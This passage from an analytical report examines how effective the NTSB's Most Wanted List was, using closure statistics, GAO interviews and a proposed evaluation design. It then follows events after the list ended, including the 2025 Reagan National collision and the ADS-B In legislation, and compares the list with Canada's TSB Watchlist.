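Four federal campaigns and a few state laws are too small a sample to judge the list by, and someone could pick other cases to support a different conclusion. The NTSB also published running totals of the listed recommendations that recipients had carried out. These totals cover far more cases but are less reliable than they look.

### The 422 improvements

The 422 improvements that the program highlighted are requests, and a request that appeared in several editions of the list is counted once for each edition. The NTSB says that these requests led recipients to carry out "numerous" related recommendations but gives no figure.

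Human fatigue accounts for 30 of the 422 lines, because it was on 25 of the 29 lists and the Board split it by mode of transportation from 2008 to 2010. Together with runway safety, positive train control and recreational boating, it makes up more than a fifth of the total. The 1996 list includes two issues twice, pilot background checks and the safety of railroad passenger cars, so there are 420 separate entries.

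Finding out what recipients did requires tracking the individual recommendations under each heading. The NTSB publicized totals from this kind of tracking for the 2019–2020 list.

### The 2019–2020 list

The NTSB had closed 35 of the 268 listed recommendations by January 2020, GAO noted, but not all of those closures were successes.

In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced the first eight closures. It rated six acceptable. It rated one unacceptable because the truck regulator FMCSA had not set up a program to monitor how well trucking and bus companies manage driver fatigue. It closed the eighth because a newer recommendation had replaced it.

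That announcement gave the verdict on each recommendation. Later ones gave a running total of recommendations that recipients had "implemented", but the totals are inconsistent. The NTSB (2019) reported 17 in December. ISHN's *8 more safety recommendations implemented from NTSB’s 2019* (2020) gave a total of 22 in early February, and the NTSB (2020) reported 33 less than three weeks later. Safety+Health's *NTSB*, a short news item, reported 38 in April.

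| Announcement | Newly carried out | Total given | Previous total plus the new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2019 | 3 | 17 | Unknown |
| Early February 2020 | 8 | 22 | 25 |
| February 24, 2020 | 2 | 33 | 24 |
| April 20, 2020 | 3 | 38 | 36 |

The figure for February 24 is probably the best. The NTSB said that 231 recommendations were still open and that recipients had carried out 33. It had also closed four as unacceptable: the one on driver fatigue and three that it announced in early February. These add up to 268 if the NTSB swapped the superseded recommendation for its replacement. They also fit GAO's figure of 35 closures in January, which would be the four unacceptable ones and 31 that recipients had carried out.

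The April total is more doubtful. It equals GAO's 35 closures plus the three new ones, and subtracting it from the full list leaves the 230 recommendations that Chairman Robert Sumwalt said recipients had still not addressed. Someone may have added the new closures to GAO's figure, which includes unacceptable closures, and described the whole sum as implemented. The true number was probably 36 or a little higher. On any of these counts, recipients had carried out roughly one in eight listed recommendations after a year.

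Most of that progress came under one heading, the safe shipment of hazardous materials, where recipients had carried out 20 of 46 recommendations, or 43 percent, by late February. Under the other nine headings, they had carried out 13 of 222, or 6 percent. Only five of the 46 hazardous materials recommendations were also in the Focused 46.

Even the 20 may represent fewer than 20 separate decisions. On January 23, 2020, the NTSB accepted the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration's response to six recommendations. Two of them followed the 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, and called for stricter pressure testing. Because the NTSB accepted the response to all six on the same day, the agency quite likely satisfied them with one or two rule changes.

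Some of the other successes were modest. The first six included a request that the National Limousine Association address safety briefings on seat belts. Another request was for the Passenger Vessel Association to tell operators of amphibious vehicles about the lessons of two crashes. Such steps may well prevent deaths, and they cost very little, but each counts the same in the totals as a nationwide limit on drinking and driving.

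### None of the Focused 46

By April 2020, 14 months into the two-year cycle, recipients had carried out none of the Focused 46. The NTSB had closed two of them anyway. It replaced one in July 2019 and rated the response to the other unacceptable in early 2020.

This is a surprisingly poor result for recommendations that the NTSB had chosen as achievable by the end of 2020. If the 33 successes by late February had been spread evenly across the list, about six would have been among the Focused 46. Twenty of the 46 needed new regulation, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Some recommendations may also have been close to completion when the count stopped.

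The bias from choosing issues that are likely to succeed is large only if the agency can predict which recommendations will succeed. The results for the Focused 46 suggest that it wasn't very good at this.

The NTSB does not appear to have published a final tally for the 2019–2020 list or said how many of the Focused 46 met its deadline.

### The last list

For the list it adopted in April 2021, the NTSB narrowed each heading to one mode of transportation. The NTSB (2021) said the headings covered "more than 100" recommendations. The NTSB's *2022 Annual Report to Congress* puts the number at 175 and says the agency had closed 25 of them (14 percent) as acceptable by December 31, 2022, almost 21 months after it adopted the list.

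Reports from about a year into the list mention eight closures, but some give 167 as the number of recommendations on the list and others give it as the number still open. It was very likely the number still open, because the annual report gives a total of 175, and eight closures would leave 167.

If so, most of the 25 closures came in the last nine months of the period. An administrative effort may partly explain this. During 2022, NTSB staff contacted many recipients that had not sent an update for some time, and often found that the recipient had finished the work without telling them. A closure can therefore come much later than the action itself, which in some cases may have happened before the list came out.

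The figure of 25 closures may also be too high. According to a footnote in the annual report, the NTSB counts closures for the list by recipient, as it usually does, so five companies that complied with the same recommendation would account for five of the 25.

The NTSB continued the list through 2023. Its annual report for that year includes a page on the end of the program, but the page has no final count of closures.

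### Listed recommendations against all recommendations

The NTSB closed 35 of the 268 recommendations on its 2019–2020 list, or 13 percent, in about eleven months. As a rough comparison, across all its recommendations it closed 196 in 2023, 163 as acceptable and 33 as unacceptable. Those 196 equal 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 recommendations open at any time.

The comparison looks worse for the list if it leaves out the unacceptable closures.

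| Recommendations | Period | Carried out | Open at the start | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 list | February 2019 to February 2020 | 33 | 268 | 12% |
| 2021 list | April 2021 to December 2022 | 25 | 175 | 8% |
| All NTSB recommendations | Average year from 2019 to 2023 | 199 | About 1,200 | 17% |

On these figures, recipients carried out listed recommendations more slowly than recommendations in general. For several reasons, this doesn't show that the list was useless, let alone harmful.

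The rate for all recommendations is somewhat inflated, because the 199 is a count of recipients while the 1,200 seems to be a count of recommendations. In an example from the NTSB's 2022 report, if 32 states satisfied one recommendation in the same year, they would add 32 to that year's acceptable closures. The NTSB made 269 acceptable closures in 2022, so one such recommendation could change the annual rate noticeably.

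The rate also varies a lot from year to year. In 2022 the NTSB closed about 300 recommendations, counting both kinds of closure, which was roughly a quarter of those open. In 2023 the share was 16 percent. That drop is much larger than the gap between 13 and 16 percent, and it happened while the same list was in force.

The most serious difficulty is that the NTSB deliberately listed some issues on which recipients were slow to act. Suppose that, without the list, recipients would have carried out only 8 percent of the 2019 recommendations within a year because so many had stalled. The list would then have raised the rate by half, to 12 percent. If recipients would have carried out 12 percent anyway, the list made no difference. The published totals are equally consistent with both cases.

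The adoption figures limit how large the list's effect could have been. Even if the list caused all 33 successes in its first year, it led recipients to carry out at most 12 percent of its recommendations. Outside hazardous materials, the limit is 6 percent. The list did not produce quick results on most of its subjects, though it could still have prepared the way for later action, as the NTSB's long campaign for positive train control did.

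### Who carries out recommendations

The NTSB's annual figures show more about which recipients comply. The 2022 and 2023 reports give separate figures for closures by Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard, so readers can compare these agencies with other recipients.

| Recipient, 2022 and 2023 combined | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
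| FAA | 44 | 30 | 59% |
| Other Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 38 | 13 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 350 | 23 or 24 | 94% |

The last row may be off by one because the NTSB gives the number of unacceptable closures in 2022 as both 33 and 34. That year the NTSB closed 17 recommendations to the FAA after an unacceptable response and 16 after an acceptable one.

"Everyone else" consists mostly of companies, states, local transit operators and trade associations. They probably do so much better because the NTSB asks them for easier things. A railroad can give its engineers a list of medicines to avoid, as Metro-North did in 2019, while the FAA often has to write and justify a new rule. A company that has just had a fatal accident also has strong reasons of its own to follow the investigators' recommendations.

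Counting closures by recipient exaggerates the gap somewhat. The table also omits recommendations that are still open, including some that recipients have resisted for years. Even so, the 35-percentage-point gap between the FAA and "everyone else" is far larger than any effect one could reasonably attribute to the list.

A comparison of listed and unlisted recommendations would therefore be misleading unless it accounted for who received them. If requests for federal rules made up a larger share of the listed recommendations than of the unlisted ones, recipients would have carried out a smaller share of the listed ones for that reason alone. No published statistical study appears to separate the effect of listing from the effects of the recipient and the kind of action requested.

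### What users of the list told GAO

GAO interviewed ten recipients (five federal agencies, three state bodies and two industry groups), and none said the list had influenced its actions. However, 14 of the 20 organizations in the sample could use listed recommendations as evidence.

The five federal agencies, all part of the Transportation Department, did tell GAO that an NTSB recommendation could strengthen the case for a new rule once their own data and analysis supported it. But that is true of any recommendation, whether or not it is on the Most Wanted List. Their account also implies that the NTSB is better able to help an agency that already wants to act than to persuade one that doesn't.

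Advocacy groups were more positive. Four said the recommendations gave them expertise they might otherwise lack, and one of them said it couldn't carry out its own investigations. Perhaps the most direct testimony in the list's favor came from the group that disagreed with the NTSB's focus on a 0.05 limit. It said a solution was generally easier to get adopted when the NTSB was concentrating on it, because of the attention the agency could attract.

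The recipients and the advocacy groups could both be right. If a safety group uses the list to persuade members of Congress, and Congress then orders an agency to write a rule, the agency's officials would truthfully say they acted because of the law, not the list. Interviews with recipients would not reveal that kind of influence, which is the kind that the automatic braking and positive train control cases make most plausible.

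Advocacy groups have little basis for saying how a campaign would have gone without the list. They also benefit from the list, so they have some reason to speak well of it. The interviews are useful for learning how people used the list, but they can't show how many more recommendations were carried out because of it.

### A better test

A researcher could get a better answer from the NTSB's public database of recommendations by marking each one as listed or unlisted. The NTSB's brochure for the 2019–2020 list groups the open recommendations under each heading, and the agency's archive links to similar documents for the lists before and after.

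The unit of analysis should be one recommendation to one recipient, which would remove the problem of counting the same request 32 times. The researcher would match each listed recommendation with an unlisted one that was similar in these respects:

- the mode of transportation
- the type of recipient
- the kind of action, such as a federal rule, a state law or a change to a company manual
- the time since the NTSB issued it
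- the NTSB's verdict on progress when the list came out

The NTSB's rating of the recipient's response matters most for separating the effect of the list from the effect of how the Board chose what to put on it. A recommendation already rated "Open—Unacceptable Response" is likely to be stalled, so the researcher should compare it with other stalled recommendations. The outcome should be the date the recipient finished the work, if the correspondence gives it, because the NTSB may not close the recommendation until years later.

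The end of the program makes a before-and-after comparison possible as well. At the end of 2023, every listed recommendation lost its place on the same day, for reasons that had nothing to do with how any one of them was doing. The researcher could calculate the share of open recommendations that recipients carried out per year in each group, then compare the changes:

*Effect of the list = (listed, before the end − listed, after the end) − (unlisted, before the end − unlisted, after the end)*

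Suppose that recipients carried out 12 percent of the listed recommendations each year before the list ended and 7 percent each year afterwards, while the annual rate for the matched recommendations fell from 10 percent to 8. The listed rate fell by five percentage points and the matched rate by two, so the estimated effect of the list would be three points a year. Subtracting the matched group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new administration that disliked regulation or a drive by NTSB staff to chase late replies.

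A statistical model could use the timing more fully. Recipients tend to complete the easy recommendations first, so those that remain open become harder on average as they age. The model would estimate the odds that a recipient completes an open recommendation in the next three months:

*log(odds) = effect of age + effect of recipient + effect of type of action + β × listed*

Here "listed" is 1 while the recommendation is on the list and 0 otherwise. If β were 0.4, being on the list would multiply the odds by about 1.5. The model would have to treat unacceptable closures as a separate outcome, because a recommendation the NTSB has given up on can no longer be recorded as a success.

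Staff attached recommendations to the 2019–2020 headings by subject rather than because they expected each one to succeed soon, and that would help such a study. The researcher should analyze the Focused 46 separately, because the NTSB chose those for their prospects of adoption.

The test would measure only what the list added to the rest of the NTSB's advocacy. The NTSB kept advocating after 2023, and if it promoted the same issues just as hard without a list, the estimate would be close to zero even if its advocacy worked well. The test would also underestimate the list's benefit if attention to a listed recommendation helped similar unlisted ones.

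The number of recommendations is also small. If recipients normally carried out 8 percent a year and the list doubled that to 16 percent, comparing 150 listed recommendations with 150 matched ones over one year would give a statistically significant result only a little more than half the time. Combining the 2019 and 2021 lists would give about 440 recommendations in each group, but still only an even chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 12 percent in one year, an effect the list might plausibly have had. The actual chance would be lower because the same recommendation can be on both lists and one rule can satisfy several recommendations. Following each group for longer and adding older lists would improve the odds.

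An agency that wanted firmer evidence of whether advocacy works would have to plan for it before publishing a list. It could choose twice as many recommendations as it had the staff to promote and draw lots to decide which half to publicize. The NTSB could have done this in 2019 by choosing 92 recommendations instead of 46. Board members might dislike letting chance decide whether to publicize a serious danger, but the agency had already decided it could not give every recommendation special attention. With only 46 recommendations in each group, the agency could detect only a large effect from a single draw, so it would need to repeat the process over several lists.

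## What happened after the list ended

The NTSB never chose issues for the list at random. At the end of 2023, it dropped the list but continued its advocacy. In the NTSB announcement, Chair Jennifer Homendy said the list had worked well, "especially in the days before social media". She said that without it, the agency could advocate more nimbly for its recommendations and for "emerging safety issues".

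The NTSB needed reporters to reach the public in 1990, but it can now do so directly through social media. Its posts on X drew more than 34 million views in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. But most of the hard recommendations depend on regulators and legislators, and the list was useful with them mainly because safety groups could cite it.

The point about flexibility is harder to reconcile with the Board's recent decisions. It had approved a three-year cycle in 2022 to give its campaigns more time, but little more than a year later the agency wanted more freedom to change topics. The NTSB had always been free to campaign on unlisted issues, so ending the list mainly freed staff from having to spend time on ten fixed topics.

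### A web page and accident meetings

In 2024 the agency added a "Safety Issues" section to its website to highlight "key safety recommendations that require further action", according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2024*. That description also fits the Most Wanted List, but the Board adopted each list by vote for a set period, so outsiders could count its recommendations and check later how many of them recipients had carried out. That is much harder with a web page that staff can revise at any time. The 2022 order that required a written case for every proposed issue applied to the list, so it presumably lapsed too. If so, the agency gave up some of the openness that GAO had asked for.

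Much of the NTSB's publicity now responds to a particular accident. In 2024, it held two community meetings for residents of East Palestine, Ohio, as well as its final Board meeting on the derailment and chemical release there. After a teenage driver's collision with a truck killed six people in Tishomingo, Oklahoma, it issued a safety alert and ran a public webinar on drugged driving by young people.

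Staff also use new accidents to renew old requests. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but in its June 2025 report on the accident the NTSB raised the danger to infants held on adults' laps, more than 18 years after taking infant restraints off the list. An accident gives reporters a current story, which the list seldom did. But staff get fewer chances to raise dangers that rarely cause spectacular accidents.

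### The end of the advocacy division

The NTSB no longer appears to have a separate advocacy division. In the 2024 report, its communications office has five divisions, including Safety Advocacy. The 2025 report lists four: Media Relations, Government and Industry Affairs, Safety Recommendations, and Investigative Support Services.

The NTSB still advocates for its recommendations. Government and Industry Affairs now tracks state bills, supports testimony, helps run public events and sends safety messages to industry, in addition to its older job of dealing with Congress and state officials after major accidents. The NTSB's *Advocacy* page still calls advocating for recommendations "a key part" of the agency's mission.

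The NTSB is doing less advocacy, at least by its own counts. It gave testimony or other support to state legislative committees 28 times in 2023, 23 times in 2024 and 19 times in 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is probably worse than it looks, because Texas, Montana and a few other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 2025 should have been busier. Outreach presentations and events fell from 375 in 2024 to 296 in 2025, and a separate count for Board members fell from about 93 to about 55.

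The NTSB therefore reduced its advocacy around the same time as it ended the list. A simple comparison of adoption before and after 2023 cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Fewer closures, mostly for other reasons

Recipients satisfied far fewer recommendations in 2024 and 2025 than in the list's last three years.

| Period | List in force | Closed, acceptable, per year |
|---|---|---|
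| 2019–2020 | Yes | About 123 |
| 2021 | Yes | About 316 |
| 2022 | Yes | 269 |
| 2023 | Yes | 163 |
| 2024 | No | 79 |
| 2025 | No | 113 |

The first two figures follow from the five-year averages in the annual reports. Those averages are 199 a year for 2019 to 2023 and 188 a year for 2021 to 2025. On these numbers, acceptable closures fell by roughly 60 percent, from an average of about 249 a year in 2021 to 2023 to about 96 a year afterward.

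The end of the list can explain very little of this drop. By the end of 2022, the last list had produced 25 acceptable closures in 21 months, or about 14 a year. Even if all of those had depended on the list, losing them would account for less than a tenth of the drop. Closures were also falling well before the list ended, from about 316 in 2021 to 163 in 2023. They had been unusually high in 2021 and 2022, helped in 2022 by the staff's drive to chase late replies. Compared with 2019 and 2020, when the list was also in effect, the drop is only about a fifth.

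Differences in compliance among recipients hardly changed. In 2025 the NTSB closed 15 recommendations to the FAA, nine of them (60 percent) as acceptable, compared with 59 percent in 2022 and 2023. For recipients outside the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard, the acceptable share was 94 percent in both periods. The FAA figure is based on very few cases, but it provides no evidence that the agency became less cooperative after the list ended.

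The NTSB issued 132 recommendations in 2024 and 131 in 2025. The 2025 figure rises to 302 if each recipient is counted separately, partly because recommendations on natural gas went to every state. By that count, the agency closed only 125 that year as acceptable or unacceptable, so the backlog very likely grew. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response, including 62 to NHTSA, 60 to the FAA and 38 to the Federal Railroad Administration.

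Some improvements never enter these figures because they happen before the NTSB makes a recommendation. The agency calls them "safety actions" and recorded 193 in 2024 and 356 in 2025. These may not all have resulted from NTSB investigations, since the agency's definition includes actions that began independently of one. In one case, a Boston-area streetcar passed a double-red signal and derailed, and investigators could not tell why the operator had made the mistake because the car had no cameras. They raised this with the transit authority, which began installing cameras on all its streetcars in April 2025. The authority had just had an accident and was willing to act, so no list or campaign was needed.

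### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, thirteen months after the list ended, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The jet was American Airlines Flight 5342, arriving from Wichita, Kansas. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest plane crash on U.S. soil since 2001.

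Investigators found that helicopters on Route 4 could pass too close to airplanes landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15. Thirty-seven days after the collision, on March 7, the NTSB sent the FAA two urgent recommendations to keep that traffic apart. According to Homendy's message in the 2025 annual report, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

The FAA acted much faster than it had on the NTSB's urgent request after TWA Flight 800. That request spent ten years on the list without the FAA making it mandatory. This time, the FAA could change helicopter routes near one airport without writing a rule or asking airlines to buy anything, and 67 people had just died there. The NTSB was slower to record the change. It closed only one urgent aviation recommendation as acceptable in 2025, so at least one of the two from March had not reached that status by the end of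 the year.

The NTSB also kept the investigation in public view. It held a 33-hour hearing over three days in the summer of 2025 and timed its final Board meeting for the first anniversary of the collision. The Board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airplanes, and for failing to review its data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters away (Shepardson 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). It also found fault with the Army's safety oversight and with air traffic control procedures, and issued 50 recommendations (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

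### A request from 2008

The most contested of the 50 recommendations concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, altitude and speed every second. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives these broadcasts, so its crew can see nearby traffic on a display and hear a warning. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) explains that aircraft in most controlled airspace must already have ADS-B Out, but they don't need ADS-B In. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), and the FAA has never required it.

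NTSB simulations suggested that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, so the simulation for the jet must have assumed either that it was or that a ground station relayed its position from radar, which the system can do.

The Black Hawk was not broadcasting its position, partly because its equipment had failed. The crew also had permission to fly without broadcasting, even though they were only on a training flight. A 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon exempted certain military aircraft because anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow the signals, and Congress then wrote the exemption into law.

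### Two bills and a public verdict

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would require ADS-B In and limit the military exemption to "sensitive government missions". In February 2026 House leaders brought it up under a fast-track procedure that needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The bill got 264 votes to 133, one short. Republicans voted 132 to 77 against it, while almost every Democrat voted for it.

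In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. The bill left ADS-B standards to the FAA and gave military aircraft more exemptions. The NTSB had objected to the original version because it did not fully adopt several recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In.

The two chambers then stalled. In late July, months into the standoff, Homendy publicly urged them to settle (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). She called each day without all 50 recommendations in place a "continued and unacceptable risk to public safety". The FAA administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that month that his agency could act on ADS-B by itself but would prefer direction from Congress. That preference makes sense, since the FAA would otherwise have to justify the cost of a rule.

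On September 14 the NTSB announced that 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations were unacceptable, partly because the FAA had not indicated whether it intended to write a rule on ADS-B In. The FAA had done some of what the NTSB wanted. It had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. As usual, the unacceptable ratings carried no penalty, and the 11 recommendations stayed open. But the announcement came the day before Homendy and some of the victims' families were due to appeal to Congress again, so it gave them new publicity and a simple number to cite. Homendy asked Reuters "how many more decades have to go by" before the NTSB had to repeat its recommendation after another tragedy.

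The NTSB's case grew stronger in October, when the Army released an investigation report that recommended ADS-B In receivers for all its flights in heavy urban areas. The report did not go as far as the Senate bill and was not the Pentagon's official position, but it made the military objection to the bill harder to defend. The families had circulated the report before the Army made it public.

On November 17 Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal on civilian aircraft at an event the families had organized outside the Capitol. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the military provisions were still unsettled. A week later, as the Army prepared to resume training flights near the airport after a pause of almost two years, Homendy pressed for safety fixes first, according to Carter (2026) in *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before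 Army resumes flights near DCA*.

The negotiators reached a final agreement on December 7, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the text requires ADS-B In and narrows the military exemption so that it no longer covers routine or proficiency flights. The FAA would have a year to change its regulations and agreements to match the narrower exemption. The bill also orders safety reviews of helicopter routes nationwide and creates a joint office to improve coordination between the FAA and the Defense Department. Both chambers still have to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, or lawmakers will have to start again.

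The negotiators ended up close to the NTSB's position on the main point in dispute. The agency deserves a good part of the credit, because the compromise was meant to address the 50 recommendations from its investigation, and the NTSB had objected when the original House bill fell short of them. But the senators, the pilots' union and the families wanted the same thing. Cantwell thanked the families in her announcement, and they could organize a rally for a bill, which the NTSB may not do.

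### What a list would have added

After the aircraft collided, a list would probably have added very little. A heading such as "Require cockpit traffic displays" might have given reporters another reason to mention the subject, but the crash was already among the biggest news stories in the country. Congress was also working on two bills, and the NTSB was asking for all 50 recommendations at once.

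The case also gives some support to Homendy's argument about flexibility. If the Board had kept to its three-year cycle, the next list would have covered 2024 to 2026, and members would have chosen its headings a year before the collision. They could have amended the list or campaigned on an unlisted issue, but staff would also have had ten other headings to promote.

A list might have done more good before the crash, but the record offers little support for that. The NTSB had first asked for ADS-B In about 15 years before the list ended, yet the last edition's two aviation headings covered safety management systems and flight recorders, not traffic displays. A list was also unlikely to include the helicopter route, because an issue needed an open recommendation to qualify and the NTSB drew most of its recommendations from accidents it had already investigated. Its staff collected the evidence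 of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport only after the collision.

The end of the list could do the most harm to recommendations that no recent disaster supports. NHTSA has more open recommendations with unacceptable responses than the FAA does, and most road deaths occur in crashes that get little national attention. The victims' families rarely have a single event to organize around. The list at least gave road safety regular publicity from the NTSB, though recipients still resisted the agency's main requests on distraction and impaired driving after both had appeared many times.

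### A smaller Board

The Board's independence has come under more pressure since the list ended. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term was over. By law a president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB's 2024 annual report shows four members in office and no vice chairman. The 2025 report no longer includes one of those four, J. Todd Inman. It shows a new member, John DeLeeuw, and one empty seat.

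The next departure was voluntary. On August 28, 2026, the NTSB announced that Michael Graham, by then vice chairman, was retiring (NTSB, 2026). *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that his retirement would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived before October 2.

Despite this, the NTSB has continued to criticize the administration's own regulator. It found 11 of the FAA's replies unacceptable 16 months after Brown's removal, and it opposed the House's approach to military aircraft. But members who know they can lose their jobs have a reason to be careful, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if the Board had softened a criticism or decided not to make a recommendation.

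The shortage of members also leaves fewer people to testify, give speeches and visit accident sites. Members used to promote about two list issues each. The Board now has three members, the legal quorum. If one more left before a replacement arrived, the Board could not adopt major accident reports, issue recommendations or rule on the replies.

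## Similar tools used by other investigation boards

Like the NTSB, three other boards have been able to recommend safety measures but not order them. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada investigates air, marine, rail and pipeline accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. Both keep a priority list like the one the NTSB gave up. The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board never had such a list, but its creators loosely modeled it on the NTSB to investigate digital incidents.

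| | NTSB | Canadian board | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Statute | Executive order |
| Can compel evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main regulators to address | FAA and other federal transport agencies | Transport Canada | Federal workplace safety and environmental agencies | No single one |
| Duty to reply | Transportation Secretary, in 90 days | Federal ministers, in 90 days | Both regulators, in 180 days | None |
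| Public tracking of recommendations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently none |
| Priority list | 1990 to 2023 | Since 2010 | Since 2013 | Never |

### Canada's Watchlist

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2010) launched its Watchlist on March 16, 2010, with nine issues, including collisions at railway crossings. Flight International immediately compared it to the NTSB's list. The board's chair, Wendy Tadros, said that investigators often arrived at an accident and found problems they had raised before. According to NEWS1130's *Transportation Safety Board to improve critical safety issues* (2010), the board had rated the responses to 67 percent of its recommendations over the previous 20 years as fully satisfactory and 6 percent as unsatisfactory. Tadros was most concerned about the remaining 27 percent.

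The Canadian board's legal position is very close to the NTSB's. Its governing act makes it independent and lets investigators demand documents and testimony. A federal minister who receives a recommendation has 90 days to tell the board in writing what the government has done or will do, or why it will not do what the board asked. Most recommendations go to Transport Canada, which regulates air, marine and rail transport, so the board has one main recipient to press.

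The board's chair told a parliamentary committee that staff look for patterns in accident statistics, review recommendations that recipients have not carried out, and suggest additions to and removals from the Watchlist (testimony published by openparliament.ca). The board also consulted industry before the 2025 edition, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Annual Report to Parliament 2024–25*. The chair said the risk did not have to be immediate, but it had to be "ongoing and persistent", and the action the board wanted must not yet have been taken (openparliament.ca). Likelihood of success does not seem to be a criterion, so the Watchlist is likely to collect problems that are hard to solve, as the NTSB's list did under its 2021 criteria.

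The main difference from the NTSB's list is that the Canadian board publishes its conditions for removing an issue. For the transport of flammable liquids by rail, the conditions were that railways analyze and manage the risks of their routes and that the industry retire the least crash-resistant tank cars sooner. The board removed the issue once it judged that both conditions had been met, although the chair acknowledged that moving dangerous goods would always carry some risk.

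Other conditions are harder to check. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2025) sets three for its current entry on regulatory surveillance, which means Transport Canada's inspections and audits. The department must show that it can identify when operators break the rules, make sure they correct problems promptly, and confirm that they can manage their own safety effectively. People could reasonably disagree about whether the department had met the third condition. But Transport Canada at least knows what the board wants, and outsiders can ask both the department and the board about it. When the NTSB removed an issue, its list did not show whether recipients had resolved it or refused to act.

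The board issued a new Watchlist every two years from 2010 to 2022 and then waited three years. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB WATCHLIST* (2025), a news release of October 15, 2025, named seven issues:

- commercial fishing safety
- runway overruns
- runway incursions
- train crews not following signals
- fatigue management
- safety management
- regulatory surveillance

The Canadian board also added substance use in the marine and rail sectors as an "emerging" issue, and it removed uncontrolled movements of rail equipment after closing two related recommendations as fully satisfactory. It will now add and remove issues at any time instead of waiting for the next edition. This weakens the NTSB's argument that it had to end its list to become more nimble, because the Canadian board gained the same flexibility by changing the schedule and keeping the list. However, outsiders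 will find it harder to measure progress without fixed editions unless the board keeps a dated record of every change.

### What the Watchlist achieved

The early results look much like the NTSB's. When the first Watchlist came out, recipients had fully carried out only five of the 42 recommendations behind it. In September 2010 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2010) announced a target of 100 percent. AIN's *TSB of Canada Updates Safety Watchlist* (2012) reported Tadros as saying that, by June 2012, recipients had corrected the problems behind more than a third of 41 recommendations. If that third includes the original five, recipients completed at least nine more in 27 months, or about 11 percent a year of those outstanding. The rates for the NTSB's last two lists were 12 and 8 percent.

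In October 2025 the board posted on social media that 32 of the 43 recommendations it had issued relating to the Watchlist were still active, according to an unofficial mirror of the TSB of Canada's posts (2025). These figures probably cover only the issues then on the list. A count of everything on the subject since 2010 would be higher, because the first list alone had 42 recommendations behind it and the board has issued 55 on fishing vessels. Issues leave the list when recipients act, so counting only those that remain will always make the Watchlist look less effective than it was.

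Some of the dangers have not diminished. Runway incursions rose 19 percent, from 539 in 2018 to 639 in 2024, after many years on the list. Runway overruns have been in every edition of the list. Transport Canada updated its rules on safety areas at the ends of runways in 2022, but the board says they still fall short of international standards.

The best evidence that the Watchlist worked comes from 2016, when the board listed "slow progress addressing TSB recommendations" as a safety issue in its own right. At the time, 52 of its recommendations had been outstanding for at least ten years, 39 of them for more than 20. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted the chair as saying, "There is no reasonable excuse for taking that long." Marc Garneau, the transport minister, welcomed the list on October 31, 2016, and said he had told his department to identify where it could move faster, according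 to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Slow progress on addressing TSB recommendations*. None of the ten recipients that GAO interviewed about the NTSB's list described a similar reaction.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Removal of Watchlist issue* gives the numbers for the next two editions. "Dormant" recommendations are, roughly, ones the board keeps on file but no longer actively pursues.

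| Watchlist | Active for ten years or more | Dormant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52 | Not counted | 52 |
| 2018 | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| 2020 | 22 | 17 | 39 |

The fall from 52 active recommendations to 22 may exaggerate the progress, because some may have gone from active to dormant. The fairest comparison is between the totals, which fell by 37 percent from 2018 to 2020. That is a large net drop, since other recommendations will have turned ten years old and joined the total during that time.

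It is less clear how much of this the listing caused. The board said that much of the progress before 2018 came from voluntary action by industry or changes in the operating environment, and that Transport Canada had made only limited progress on regulation. After 2018 it credited the department with better and faster replies. There were ten old marine recommendations in both 2016 and 2020. The board had also asked for a faster government process for acting on recommendations, but it removed the issue from the list without showing that such a process was in place. It conceded that Transport Canada sets its own priorities.

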